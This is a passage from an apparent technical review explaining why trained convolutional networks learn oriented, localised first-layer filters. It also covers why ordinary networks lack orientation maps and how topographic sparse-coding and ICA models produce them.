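Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, obtained similar filters with a different method, independent component analysis. It treats each patch as a mixture of unknown sources and looks for filters whose outputs are statistically independent, so that knowing one output gives no information about the others. Their algorithm passes each output through an S-shaped function and adjusts the filters to maximise the joint entropy of the transformed outputs. This usually makes the filter outputs as independent as possible when the sources have sharply peaked, long-tailed distributions. From 17,595 patches of four natural scenes, the algorithm learned 144 filters of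 12 × 12 pixels. Many were localised edge detectors, and others looked like small checkerboards.

Independence is a stronger condition than a lack of correlation. If the rows of a matrix W are the filters and C is the covariance matrix of the pixels, the outputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance whenever

WᵀW = C⁻¹

Many sets of filters satisfy this equation. If W is a solution and R is any rotation matrix, the mixed filters RW are also a solution, because (RW)ᵀ(RW) = WᵀRᵀRW = WᵀW. Bell and Sejnowski compare three solutions for natural images. The first is a set of gratings that fill the patch, and the second is a set of small round filters with a centre and a surround, one for each pixel. The third is the set of edge filters from independent component analysis, which in practice satisfy the equation only approximately. All three sets whiten the photographs, so whitening cannot be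 the reason for preferring edges.

### The energy profile of a trained layer

The objective of a network trained to classify photographs has no term for sparseness or independence, but the network could still learn the same filters because they help recognition. Chowers and Weiss (2022) tested that idea in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, using a measure of the whole layer that they call its energy profile.

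They begin with the principal components of the training patches, u₁, u₂ and so on. For photographs, each component is close to a grating with a single spatial frequency. The variance of the patches along component i is λᵢ², which is large for coarse gratings and small for fine ones (this λ is unrelated to the wavelength in the Gabor function). For a layer with K filters w₁ to w_K, the energy profile is

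eᵢ² = (1/K) Σₖ (wₖ · uᵢ)²

so eᵢ measures the layer's overall sensitivity to component i. To compare two layers, Chowers and Weiss correlate their profiles. They used two sets of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with 10 and 100 classes, and CelebA, a set of faces.

| Energy profiles compared | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 from different random starts | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
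| VGG-11 with different numbers of first-layer filters | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| VGG-11 and ResNet-18 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| VGG-11 with true labels and with random labels | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| VGG-11 after and before training | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.18 |

The trained layers are most sensitive to intermediate spatial frequencies, whereas random filters are about equally sensitive to all frequencies. The sensitivity profiles of layers trained from different random starts agree more closely than the individual filters that Li and colleagues compared, some of which had no good match. Layers can have similar profiles even when their individual filters differ.

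A network trained on random labels develops almost the same profile as one trained on the true labels. This counts against the explanation that the profile develops because it is useful for recognition. When labels are arbitrary, the network can only memorise the training set, and no frequency band is especially useful for telling the classes apart.

In another experiment, Chowers and Weiss fixed the first layer at its random starting weights and trained only the later layers. Deep VGG networks did as well on CIFAR-10 with the frozen layer as with a trained one, in both training and validation, because the later layers learned to compensate. A VGG first layer has 64 filters for the 27 numbers in a 3 × 3 colour patch, so even random filters lose little information. The same result would be more surprising for AlexNet, which has 96 filters for 363 numbers, because random filters would discard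 most of the patch. Some successful networks therefore don't need trained first-layer filters, but the experiment doesn't explain why training produces such consistent ones.

### A formula for linear networks

Chowers and Weiss studied this question in a network simple enough to solve. It applies K filters without rectification, averages each filter's output over the image and adds the averages. The output depends only on the mean filter and the mean patch of each image, so the gradient of the squared error is the same for every filter.

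Along component i, the mean filter's weight m follows a simple rule:

m(t) = (1 − ηλᵢ²) m(t − 1) + ηbᵢ

Here t counts the training steps, η is the learning rate and bᵢ is the covariance between the component and the label. The weight starts at zero, and its successive changes form a geometric series. Their sum grows in proportion to bᵢ at first and then levels off, sooner for components with a large variance.

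The labels enter only through bᵢ. Chowers and Weiss assume that the labels have no true correlation with any single component, and their measurements on CIFAR-10 and part of ImageNet put these correlations close to zero. In a finite training set some covariance remains by chance, and its typical size is proportional to λᵢ, because a component that varies more has larger accidental covariances with any label. This explains why true and random labels have the same effect, and it gives the formula

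eᵢ = c · λᵢ · |1 − (1 − ηλᵢ²)ᵗ| / (η²λᵢ²) + ξᵢ

The term ξᵢ comes from the random starting weights and approaches zero as those weights get smaller. Since c and η² are the same for every component, the shape of the profile depends only on |1 − (1 − ηλᵢ²)ᵗ| / λᵢ.

Take η = 0.1 and three components with variances of 4, 0.04 and 0.0004, standing for coarse, intermediate and fine gratings. Their standard deviations λᵢ are 2, 0.2 and 0.02. After one step, the coarse component has a sensitivity of 0.4/2 = 0.2 and the intermediate one has 0.004/0.2 = 0.02. Further steps give the following values:

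| Training steps | Coarse (λ² = 4) | Intermediate (λ² = 0.04) | Fine (λ² = 0.0004) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 1.65 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 4.91 | 1.96 |

The ratio of coarse to intermediate sensitivity starts at 10 to 1 and ends at about 1 to 10. This reversal is called whitening, and it almost removes the tenfold difference between the two components in the images from the layer's output. Each component's contribution to the output is its sensitivity multiplied by its standard deviation. After 1,000 steps, this is 0.50 × 2 = 1.00 for the coarse component and 4.91 × 0.2 = 0.98 for the intermediate one.

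The fine component's sensitivity would eventually reach 50, but training stops long before that. After 1,000 steps, the profile therefore peaks at the intermediate component, as the measured profiles of real networks do. In this account, sensitivity is highest in a middle band because training finishes whitening the coarse patterns but not the fine ones.

The formula fits real networks well, even though they have rectification, many layers and a different loss. Chowers and Weiss treated the number of steps as an adjustable parameter and found correlations of 0.94 for VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, 0.96 on CelebA and 0.90 on average for five ImageNet networks. Trained first layers also reduce the correlation between distant positions. At a distance of ten pixels, the correlation is above 0.5 in the raw images, almost the same in the output of random filters, and around 0.2 in the output of trained filters.

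Because one parameter was adjustable, the tests in which Chowers and Weiss changed the data are more convincing. They relabelled CIFAR-10 according to how much energy each picture had along one component, which breaks the assumption that labels and components are unrelated. The correlation between the profiles for true and random labels then fell to about zero. When they instead amplified one component in all patches, the profile changed as the formula predicts. The theorem also assumes that different patches of the same image are uncorrelated, but their measurements on raw images contradict this, so the proof does not explain why the theorem is a good approximation.

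### Different filters with the same profile

The energy profile depends on the filters only through WᵀW, since eᵢ² = uᵢᵀWᵀWuᵢ/K, so rotating the filters among themselves leaves the profile unchanged, just as rotation left whitening unchanged for Bell and Sejnowski.

Two layers can have the same profile even if only one has filters selective for orientation. Suppose a layer has two filters, a grating with vertical stripes, u₁, and a grating with horizontal stripes, u₂. Each is sharply selective for orientation, and e₁² = (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. Replacing them with (u₁ + u₂)/√2 and (u₁ − u₂)/√2 gives two checkerboards that respond equally to vertical and horizontal stripes, but e₁² = (0.5 + 0.5)/2 is still 0.5, and e₂² is also unchanged. The profile doesn't show whether filters are localised either. A set of single-pixel filters, one for each pixel, has the same flat profile as a complete set of gratings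 that fill the patch.

So the formula accounts for the band of spatial frequencies that a first layer prefers, but not for its oriented or localised filters. In the linear network, all filters also receive the same update, so each ends up as its own starting weights plus the same pattern, whereas a real first layer contains many orientations.

Training does not always produce clearly oriented filters. In *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026), the first-layer filters of a network trained on CIFAR-10 were patches of opposing colours. The paper scores each filter by the ratio of its strongest spatial frequency to its average, which is high for a grating. The mean score was 1.99 after ordinary training and 1.73 with random weights, with a spread of around 0.5 in both cases. Chowers and Weiss found almost perfect agreement between random starts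 on the same dataset, so a consistent energy profile and oriented filters seem to be separate results of training.

### The average gradient outer product

A more general theory starts from the changes to a patch that most affect the network's output. For each patch, let g be the gradient of the output with respect to the patch's pixels. The matrix ggᵀ, averaged over patches and images, is the average gradient outer product. Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks*, propose that in a trained convolutional layer

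WᵀW ∝ average of ggᵀ

Training strengthens the patterns to which the output is most sensitive. The correlation between the two matrices was above 0.9 in every convolutional layer of AlexNet and VGG-13. The relation has also been proved for one step of gradient descent from zero weights, under certain conditions.

Some of this agreement is automatic. By the chain rule, g = Wᵀh, where h is the gradient with respect to the filters' outputs, so the right-hand side equals WᵀHW, where H is the average of hhᵀ. If H were proportional to the identity matrix, the relation would hold for any filters. The correlations were lower before training, so training contributes something, but a match in the finished network does not explain how the filters formed.

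Sensitivity to edges can develop from the images and the task without a trained layer of filters. Beaglehole and colleagues showed this with a kernel machine, which makes predictions by comparing a new image with the training images and has no filters to learn. They fitted the machine, calculated its average gradient outer product M, used M to decide which patterns should count most when comparing patches, and repeated the process. On photographs of house numbers, the leading eigenvectors of M looked like edge detectors. On CIFAR-10 and on traffic signs, they often resembled Gabor functions at several orientations.

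But the eigenvectors are a way of displaying M, and a network's filters need not match them. WᵀW doesn't change when the filters are rotated among themselves, so the theory doesn't predict oriented filters over mixtures of them. Beaglehole and colleagues used such mixtures in their deeper kernel machines, drawing filters at random from a Gaussian distribution with covariance M. This gives the layer the right sensitivities on average but doesn't give each filter one clean orientation. The deep version scored 87.3% on house numbers, against 84.5% for a convolutional network with three layers. The two also differ in their final classifier, so the filters may not be responsible for the gain, but good accuracy clearly didn't require each filter to be a clean edge detector.

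Later work also casts doubt on the proportionality. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025), which proposes an alternative relation, constructs a case with four inputs in which WᵀW is almost uncorrelated with the average gradient outer product or any power of it. *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* (2026) compares the two matrices in networks that learn to imitate a known function. Between 83% and 90% of the average gradient outer product lay in the directions that function depends on, compared with 29% to 50% of WᵀW. The two shares would be equal if the matrices were exactly proportional, but the paper did not test versions of the theory in which WᵀW is proportional to a power of the average gradient outer product.

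### Localisation and non-Gaussian images

Pairwise correlations alone cannot explain localisation. Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) demonstrated this in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, using artificial images of 28 × 28 pixels. Their network had to distinguish images that vary quickly across space from images that vary slowly. It had 100 hidden units, each connected to every pixel, so the design did not restrict any unit to a small region of the image.

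Ingrosso and Goldt made the training images by passing Gaussian noise through a saturating function, which pushes the pixels towards two values and creates sharp edges. After training, about half the units had localised weights, and the others had wave-like patterns across the whole image. They then trained the same network on Gaussian images with the same covariances but no sharp edges. It did the task almost as well, but none of its units developed localised weights. As they point out, training in a linear network depends only on averages and covariances, so a linear theory cannot explain the difference. This limitation applies to the formula of Chowers and Weiss.

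*Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs* (Ricci, Bardone and Goldt, 2025) looked for the same effect in networks trained on ImageNet. It tracked the excess kurtosis of the first-layer responses, a measure that is zero for a Gaussian distribution and positive for one with a sharp peak and long tails. In three convolutional networks, excess kurtosis stayed near zero early in training and rose steeply between about 1,000 and 10,000 steps. In AlexNet, rough Gabor shapes appeared during the rise and sharpened afterwards. The filters also resemble those that independent component analysis learns from ImageNet patches. The timing suggests the network learns the same non-Gaussian structure, but doesn't prove that this structure causes the shapes.

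Training can find such structure only if it has enough examples. For one non-Gaussian direction hidden among d Gaussian ones, Ricci and colleagues showed that a standard algorithm for independent component analysis needs on the order of d⁴ examples, while plain stochastic gradient descent, the method used to train networks, needs about d³. The standard algorithm needs fewer examples on photographs. It made progress on ImageNet patches with 2d² examples, or about 29,000 for a grey patch of 11 × 11 pixels.

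Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, worked out how localisation can develop in a single rectified unit trained on a similar task. In the early part of training, its weights w follow approximately

(2/τ) dw/dt = φ(Σ₁w / √(w · Σ₁w)) − (Σ₀ + Σ₁)w

where Σ₀ and Σ₁ are the covariance matrices of the two classes and τ sets the pace. The second term limits the overall size of the weights, and the function φ, which depends on the distribution of single pixel values, determines their shape. If φ rises faster than a straight line, a region where the weights are already slightly larger grows at the expense of the rest and becomes a localised bump. If φ rises more slowly than a straight line, the differences shrink and the weights settle into a wave. For one type of input, integrating the equation put the bump in exactly the right place in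 26 of 28 simulations.

According to this theory, weights become localised only if the pixel values have clearly negative excess kurtosis, as they do when they cluster at two extremes. Lufkin and colleagues also prove that a broad class of non-Gaussian inputs, called elliptical distributions, gives sinusoidal weights even when the unit's responses have very long tails, so high kurtosis in the responses does not guarantee localisation. Independent component analysis produced localised filters for pixel values with strongly positive kurtosis, but the network did not. Lufkin and colleagues leave the comparison of the two methods on natural images to future work. They also acknowledge that their model does not produce orientation selectivity, and most of their simulations use one-dimensional inputs, which have no orientation.

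### Orientation without localisation

A network can learn oriented filters that are not localised. Torralba and Weiss (2026), in *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images*, studied networks that learn without labels by giving similar outputs to two altered versions of one image and different outputs to different images. Their network had 256 filters of 11 × 11 pixels, a nonlinearity, an average over all positions and a final linear layer. They proved that, for several simple alterations, gratings are an optimal choice of filter if the image statistics are the same at every position. The final layer then performs partial whitening.

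Averaging over positions discards the location of a pattern and leaves only the strength of each spatial frequency. In two dimensions a frequency has a direction as well as a scale, so a filter for a single frequency has an orientation. Measuring the frequencies separately also keeps the outputs nearly independent. The optimum is not unique, and some trained filters were sums of a few gratings, but most were single gratings. The networks learned gratings from fractal noise as well as from photographs, so these orientations did not come from edges in the images.

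The gratings filled the whole filter, unlike typical filters in AlexNet. Torralba and Weiss got much more localised filters when they used a stronger, standard set of alterations, which combines mirror images, crops of varying size and shape, and nonlinear changes of colour. They suggest that localised filters keep the outputs more alike under these changes. Changes of scale are one plausible reason, because enlarging a picture lowers its spatial frequencies, and a filter with only one or two stripes responds to a wider band of frequencies than a long grating does. The layer that Parthasarathy and colleagues trained without labels, which was also trained on rescaled patches, learned Gabor-like filters too.

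These results come from different networks and objectives, and nobody has yet combined them into one account of a network trained to recognise objects. According to Ricci and colleagues, even devising artificial images from which localised, oriented filters can be learned is an open challenge. Olshausen and Field showed that sparse coding can learn such filters from sums of Gabor functions, but those images are built from the same localised, oriented patterns that the learning is meant to explain.

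## Why an ordinary convolutional network has no orientation map

An orientation map requires a surface on which some units are neighbours. A convolutional layer has two candidates, the grid of image positions and the list of channels. Preferred orientation cannot vary across the grid, and the order of the channels is arbitrary.

### Position in the image

Each channel applies one filter at every position, so all its units have the same preferred orientation. If channel 7 responds best to vertical edges in the top left corner of an image, it responds best to vertical edges everywhere else. An orientation map of the channel would be a single colour. Training cannot change this, because a change to a shared weight changes every unit in the channel at once.

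Replacing each image position with a small block that holds one unit from every channel would still produce a sheet on which preferred orientation varies. In a layer with 64 filters and 98 × 98 positions, each block would be 8 × 8 units and the whole sheet 784 × 784. Each block would resemble a hypercolumn. But all the blocks would be identical, so whether neighbouring units had similar preferences would depend only on how the 64 channels were arranged within a block.

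### The order of the channels

A filter in the second layer adds up contributions from all the channels of the first. If yₖ is the response of channel k, the response of second-layer filter m is

zₘ(i, j) = max(0, cₘ + Σₖ Σᵤ Σᵥ vₘₖ(u, v) · yₖ(i + u, j + v))

where vₘₖ holds the weights that filter m gives to channel k, and cₘ is a learned constant. A sum does not depend on the order of its terms. If an engineer swaps filters 7 and 50, along with their constants and the second layer's weights for them, every zₘ stays the same, and so does the network's final output.

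For example, suppose channel 7 gives a response of 5 and channel 50 a response of 2, and the second layer multiplies them by weights of 3 and −1. The total is 15 − 2 = 13. Swapping both the filters and their weights gives −2 + 15, which is still 13. Swapping only the filters would give 6 − 5 = 1, so the weights must be swapped too to keep the total the same.

*Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (2022) gives a short proof for fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from the whole previous layer, and notes that it also applies to the channels of a convolutional network. In a ResNet, which has shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output, all the layers that the shortcuts join must be reordered in the same way. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Laurent, Aldea and Franchi, 2023) traces the idea to work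 by Robert Hecht-Nielsen in 1990.

A network works equally well with its channels in any order, and training does not favour any order if the starting weights are independent draws from one distribution. Suppose two copies of a network start out identical, except that the second has filters 7 and 50 swapped, together with the matching weights. Given the same training images, both copies produce the same outputs and errors, so filter 7 in the first copy receives the same update as filter 50 in the second. After each training step, the copies still differ only by the swap. Since the two starting points are equally likely, the two finished arrangements are too. The same reasoning applies to all 64! possible orders of 64 filters.

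Tsuchida, Roosta and Gallagher (2018), in *Exchangeability and Kernel Invariance in Trained MLPs*, prove this for fully connected networks with any batch size and several common training methods, including stochastic gradient descent and Adam. The same steps work for a convolutional layer, because the update to a shared filter is a sum over image positions and the swap moves the whole sum. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, does not change the result because it depends only on the sizes of the weights.

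Laurent and colleagues show the effect in a network with only two hidden units. They plotted the two output weights from each of 10,000 trained copies. The main cluster of solutions appeared twice, as mirror images, because the copies had found the same solution with the units in either order.

AlexNet is a slight exception. After rectification, its first layer divides each response by a quantity that depends on the channels next to it in the list:

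bₖ = aₖ / (2 + 10⁻⁴ Σ aⱼ²)^0.75

Here aₖ is the response of channel k, and the sum runs over that channel and the two on each side of it, at the same image position. If a channel responds at 100 and the other four respond at 0, the result is about 44. If all five respond at 100, the result is about 23. The order of the channels therefore affects the output, and training could in principle favour some orders, though it is not obvious which. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, who introduced AlexNet in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, call the order arbitrary and say that they fixed it before training. They report no similarity between neighbouring channels.

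### A chance test for a map

Suppose a layer's 64 filters sit on an 8 × 8 sheet in order of channel number. Each row has seven pairs of horizontal neighbours and each column has seven pairs of vertical neighbours, which makes 56 + 56 = 112 pairs. The test averages the difference in preferred orientation within each pair over all pairs. Because orientations repeat after 180°, no difference exceeds 90°.

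If the preferred orientations are random and independent, with every angle equally likely, the difference within each pair is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0° to 90°. Its mean is 45° and its standard deviation is 90/√12, or about 26°. The average over 112 pairs has a standard error of 26/√112, or about 2.5°. Each filter belongs to several pairs, but this does not change the standard error, because the differences in any two pairs are uncorrelated. About 95% of random layouts should have an average difference between 40° and 50°.

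Smooth maps have a far lower average difference in orientation between neighbouring filters. In the simplest one, every filter in a column has the same preferred orientation, and the orientation turns by 22.5° from each column to the next, so that eight columns complete the cycle. The 56 vertical pairs differ by 0° and the 56 horizontal pairs by 22.5°, so the average is 11.25°, almost 14 standard errors below chance. A single pinwheel in the middle of the sheet has an even lower average, although the four filters around its centre differ by 45° from one to the next.

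| Layout of 64 filters on an 8 × 8 sheet | Mean difference between neighbours |
|---|---|
| Random | 45° (standard error 2.5°) |
| One pinwheel at the centre | 8.9° |
| Stripes that repeat every eight columns | 11.25° |
| Stripes that repeat every four columns | 22.5° |
| Alternating columns of 0° and 90° | 45° |

The alternating columns are perfectly regular but score the same as a random layout. The test detects smoothness, so it can miss a map whose column spacing is only two or three filters.

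Some real filters have no clear orientation, so the test has to leave them out. If only 40 of the 64 are oriented, a random layout has about 43 adjacent pairs in which both filters are oriented, and the standard error rises to about 4°. The preferred orientations may also be unevenly distributed. If they are spread evenly over only a 90° range, two filters chosen at random differ by just 30° on average, and a random layout could easily be mistaken for an orientation map. Comparing the real score with the scores from many random shuffles of the same filters over the sheet corrects for this.

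Shuffling also accounts for dependence between trained filters. Training may make them cover different orientations, but the result of Tsuchida and colleagues implies that this affects all pairs alike, so channels 7 and 8 are no more likely to be similar, or different, than channels 7 and 50. Consistent with this, an ordinary ResNet-18 that researchers used as a baseline in work on competition between filters had no orderly arrangement.

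### Locally connected layers

In a locally connected layer, each unit covers a small patch of the image and learns its own weights. One unit can learn to prefer vertical edges while the unit beside it prefers horizontal ones, so preferred orientation can vary across the image. V1 is more like this kind of layer than a convolutional one, since its cells do not share connection weights.

However, allowing filters to differ between positions does not make neighbouring filters similar. Suppose the layer has 64 units at each position and the next layer also has separate weights for each position. An engineer can then reorder the units at one position without changing those at any other, as long as the next layer's weights are reordered to match. The argument about training now applies to each position separately, so unit 7 at one position is as likely to end up resembling unit 50 at the next position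 as it is to resemble unit 7 there. Tsuchida and colleagues consider only fully connected networks, but the argument still applies because a locally connected layer is a fully connected one in which most weights stay at zero, and reordering the units that share a patch leaves those zeros in place.

Neighbouring patches overlap, so they contain many of the same edges. The same range of orientations is therefore useful to the units for each patch, but which unit learns which orientation depends largely on the random starting weights, which are independent from one unit to the next.

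The permutation argument is weaker in some designs. If each position has only one unit, there is nothing to reorder, so the argument cannot rule out a slight similarity between neighbours caused by their overlapping inputs. It also fails if the next layer shares its weights across positions. A second-layer filter then gives unit 7 the same weight at every position, which makes it useful for unit 7 to have similar tuning at every position. A locally connected network trained as a control, without a spatial loss to make neighbouring weights similar, had no map.

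### Separate streams

AlexNet's first layer does have some order. The network was too large for the memory of one graphics processor, so Krizhevsky and colleagues split it between two, with 48 first-layer filters on each. The two halves exchange no information until the third layer, so second-layer filters receive input only from the first-layer filters on their own processor. After training, the filters on one processor were mostly colour-free and those on the other were mostly specific to colour. Krizhevsky and colleagues report that this happens in every run, whatever the random starting weights, although which processor gets the colour filters can vary.

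The split is possible because the divided wiring breaks part of the permutation symmetry. Swapping two filters on the same processor, along with their matching weights, changes the output only slightly, through the division by neighbouring responses. Swapping filters between processors changes the output because each filter then feeds the wrong second-layer filters. The two processors as wholes are still interchangeable, so either can become the colour one.

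Voss and colleagues (2021), in *Branch Specialization*, found the same division when they retrained AlexNet, when they split the early layers of other networks in two, and when they trained on pictures of places instead of ImageNet. They call the general phenomenon branch specialisation. A branch is a part of a network that runs separately for several layers before rejoining the rest. Branch specialisation also occurs in deeper layers. In one layer of InceptionV1, all 30 curve-related units were in a branch with only 96 of the layer's 480 units. The probability of this happening by chance is below one in 10²⁰, but this branch also had larger filters than the others, which may have contributed.

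Voss and colleagues explain this with a feedback loop, which they offer as an intuition and did not test directly. If a branch happens to start with slightly more colour filters, its second layer can build colour features more easily, and those features make further colour filters in the first layer more useful. They found a related pattern in InceptionV1, whose first two layers are not divided into branches. When they analysed the strengths of the connections between those layers, they found that the main difference was between colour and black-and-white filters, which tend to connect to different second-layer filters. In an undivided layer, this grouping exists only in the connections, and the filters of each group are scattered through the channel list.

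The split may be less reliable than the first reports suggest. Tamura (2024), in *An analysis of information segregation in parallel streams*, trained 16 versions of AlexNet with two streams that stayed separate through all five convolutional layers. The two streams' first-layer filters differed significantly in colour selectivity in 12 networks and in orientation selectivity in 10. The size of the difference was unrelated to accuracy. Some networks used different batch sizes or learning rates. Smaller batches tended to give a clearer split, but the result varied a good deal even among networks with the same batch size. Tamura's design differs from the original AlexNet's, so these results do not directly contradict the claim that the split appears in every run.

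The streams in these networks do not form an orientation map, because they differ in how selective their filters are for orientation, not in which orientation the filters prefer. Adding more streams does not necessarily change that. When Voss and colleagues divided a first layer into four branches, the filters separated by colour and spatial frequency, and Tamura got a similar result with a three-stream network. Within each stream, the channel order is still arbitrary.

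Dividing the filters much more finely does group them by preferred orientation. Tamura (2025), in *Acquisition of similar properties by filters in the same stream*, divided the first layer of an AlexNet-like network into 32 streams of two filters each. The streams merged in pairs from one layer to the next until two remained in the fifth layer. The distance between two filters is then the number of layers before their outputs meet. Filters in the same stream often came to prefer similar orientations. In one pair, both filters preferred an orientation within 2° of vertical, but their phases were almost opposite.

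Tamura measured the difference in preferred orientation between pairs of filters, as in the chance test, and found that it was significantly related to distance in 11 of 16 trained networks. Overall, filters in the same stream were more alike than filters whose outputs met only in the fourth layer or later. Filters in the same stream were still more alike than filters in different streams when Tamura kept all 32 streams separate to the end of the convolutional layers, so this similarity does not require the streams to merge.

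The two filters within a stream are still interchangeable, as are the two streams in each merging pair. The wiring therefore groups the filters into a hierarchy, but it does not arrange them on a surface where orientation could change gradually in every direction. Dividing the network also reduced its accuracy. The correct class was among its five best guesses for 44–46% of images, compared with about 82% for the original AlexNet. Grouping by orientation had no clear benefit, since deleting a stream whose two filters preferred similar orientations did no more damage than deleting one whose filters preferred different orientations.

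### Sorting filters after training

Any order of the channels gives the same output, so a map is easy to produce from a finished network. Sorting 64 filters with evenly spaced preferred orientations by angle and filling the 8 × 8 sheet one column at a time makes vertical neighbours differ by 180/64 = 2.8° and horizontal neighbours by eight times as much, 22.5°. The average difference between neighbours is 12.7°, about 13 standard errors below chance.

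This score is not evidence about training, because filters with random weights also have preferred orientations, even if most of them are weakly selective, and sorting them the same way would give a similar score. The chance test is valid only if the layout does not depend on the orientations, and sorting makes it depend on them. The sorted network also works as it did before, so the new arrangement cannot have played any part in what the network learned.

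More elaborate methods have the same limitation. In *Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space*, Doshi and Konkle (2023) took a trained AlexNet and fitted a self-organising map to the responses of the 4,096 units in its last layer before the output. The map is a 20 × 20 grid of new units, each tuned to its own combination of the 4,096 responses. Over 50,000 images, the fitting gradually moved the new units' tuning towards the network's responses, with neighbouring units moving towards similar responses. AlexNet's own weights did not change.

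The finished grid had one large region that responded more to animals, another that responded more to inanimate objects, and clusters selective for faces and for scenes. Human visual cortex has similar regions, but the grid also had a cluster for cars, which the cortex lacks, and had no distinct cluster for bodies. When Doshi and Konkle fitted the same kind of grid to an untrained AlexNet or to raw pixels, the large-scale division between animals and objects did not appear.

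Those controls show that the division depends on features AlexNet learned. They do not show that AlexNet arranged those features in space, because the rule that makes neighbours similar comes from the self-organising map, and the 400 units on the map's grid are not AlexNet's. Doshi and Konkle do not claim that it did. They asked whether a smooth layout of a single set of features could account for the organisation of object-selective cortex, and they say their algorithm is not meant as a direct model of how the cortex develops.

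To show that a network has learned a map, researchers have to assign positions to its filters or units before training and use the same positions in the test. Even with assigned positions, the filters of an ordinary convolutional network would score close to 45°, because neither the wiring nor the training objective depends on those positions.

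## Maps from pooling over neighbouring filters

*Emergence of Topography and Complex Cell Properties from Natural Images* (Hyvärinen and Hoyer, 1999) described a model whose training objective depends on the positions of its filters on a grid, and several later models use the same idea. The designer assigns each filter a position before training, and the model pools responses over small, overlapping neighbourhoods of the grid. Training favours filters that leave most neighbourhoods inactive for any one image. Filters that tend to respond to the same images end up as neighbours, and because such filters mostly have similar preferred orientations, the grid becomes an orientation map.

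### The group-sparsity penalty

Ordinary sparse coding penalises each response separately, so it makes no difference where the active filters are. The group-sparsity penalty adds up one number for each neighbourhood instead:

P = Σᵢ √(Σⱼ wᵢⱼ zⱼ²)

Here zⱼ is the response of filter j to the current image patch, and the inner sum runs over the filters in neighbourhood i. The fixed weights wᵢⱼ are either all equal or larger near the neighbourhood's centre.

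Suppose the grid wraps around, with its left edge joined to its right and its top to its bottom, and a 3 × 3 neighbourhood surrounds every filter. Each filter then belongs to nine neighbourhoods. If all the weights are 1 and only two filters respond, each with a strength of 1, a neighbourhood that contains one of them contributes 1 and a neighbourhood that contains both contributes √2, or 1.41. The penalty depends on how many neighbourhoods the two filters share:

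| Position of the second filter | Shared neighbourhoods | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Next to the first in the same row | 6 | 6√2 + 6 = 14.5 |
| Diagonally next to the first | 4 | 4√2 + 10 = 15.7 |
| Two columns away in the same row | 3 | 3√2 + 12 = 16.2 |
| Three or more columns away | 0 | 18 |

The reduction in penalty comes from the square root, which makes a second active filter in a neighbourhood add less than the first. Without the square root, the penalty would be 18 in every row of the table. The reduction also requires both filters to respond to the same image. If they respond to different images, each image adds 9 and the total is 18 wherever the filters are.

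Training changes the weights of the filter at each fixed grid position until neighbours often respond together. With pooling over neighbouring filters, exchanging filters 7 and 50 usually changes the objective, so the permutation argument no longer applies. Shifting the whole map around the wrapped grid still does not change the objective, so chance determines where any particular pinwheel forms.

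A map forms only if the neighbourhoods overlap. Each filter then belongs to several neighbourhoods, so similarity carries over from one to the next. If the grid were cut into separate blocks, filters within a block would still come to respond together, but nothing would determine which blocks lay side by side. The filters would form groups but no map, much like the streams in Tamura's divided networks.

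### Topographic independent component analysis

In *Topographic Independent Component Analysis*, Hyvärinen, Hoyer and Inki (2001) started from a shortcoming of ordinary independent component analysis, which is that its outputs are not fully independent on photographs. The outputs are uncorrelated, but their squares, which Hyvärinen and colleagues call energies, tend to rise and fall together. For example, a strong vertical contour drives several vertical filters at once, although the sign of each response depends on exactly where the contour falls.

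Two filter responses can be uncorrelated while their energies, the squared responses, are correlated. For example, let the responses be s₁ = σz₁ and s₂ = σz₂, where z₁ and z₂ are each independently +1 or −1 at random and σ² is 0 for half the patches and 2 for the rest. The product s₁s₂ averages zero, so the responses are uncorrelated. But the energies are either both 0 or both 2, so they are perfectly correlated. In topographic independent component analysis, neighbouring filters on the grid share much of their σ, and filters far apart share none.

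The exact likelihood of this model contains an integral that has no usable solution, so Hyvärinen and colleagues maximise an approximation to it:

Σₜ Σᵢ G(Σⱼ h(i, j)(wⱼ · xₜ)²)

Here xₜ is a whitened image patch, wⱼ is a filter, and h(i, j) is 1 if filters i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. One of their choices for G is a negative square root, which makes the expression the negative of the group-sparsity penalty.

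They also require the filters to be orthogonal to one another after whitening. Otherwise neighbouring filters could respond together simply by becoming copies of each other. Two Gabor functions with the same orientation, frequency and position are nearly orthogonal if their phases differ by 90°, so neighbours can share all three and differ only in phase. The filters learned from photographs follow this pattern.

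Pooling over such neighbours also gives a model of complex cells. If one filter responds to a drifting grating as cos φ and its neighbour as sin φ, the sum of their squares is 1 at every phase φ. In a test with a 25 × 25 grid of filters, the weakest pooled response across phases was usually at least half the strongest. The pooled responses were about as selective for orientation as the single filters.

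The size of the neighbourhood affects which property dominates the map. Hyvärinen and colleagues learned 160 filters from 50,000 patches of 16 × 16 pixels with each of three neighbourhoods. A cross of five filters gave only weak order, close to the result of ordinary independent component analysis. With 3 × 3 neighbourhoods, spatial frequency was an important factor in the arrangement. With 5 × 5 neighbourhoods, orientation and position overrode spatial frequency, and the filters became somewhat longer.

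The ordering reduced efficiency only slightly. They estimated that the outputs were about 2% further from independence than the ordinary method's, whereas replacing the independent components with principal components made the same measure 50% worse.

### Topographic maps for recognition

Kavukcuoglu, Ranzato and colleagues (2009), in *Learning Invariant Features through Topographic Filter Maps*, added the group-sparsity penalty to sparse coding. Their aim was a practical one, to learn image features that change little when an object shifts or turns. For each patch x they minimise

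½‖x − Dz‖² + λP

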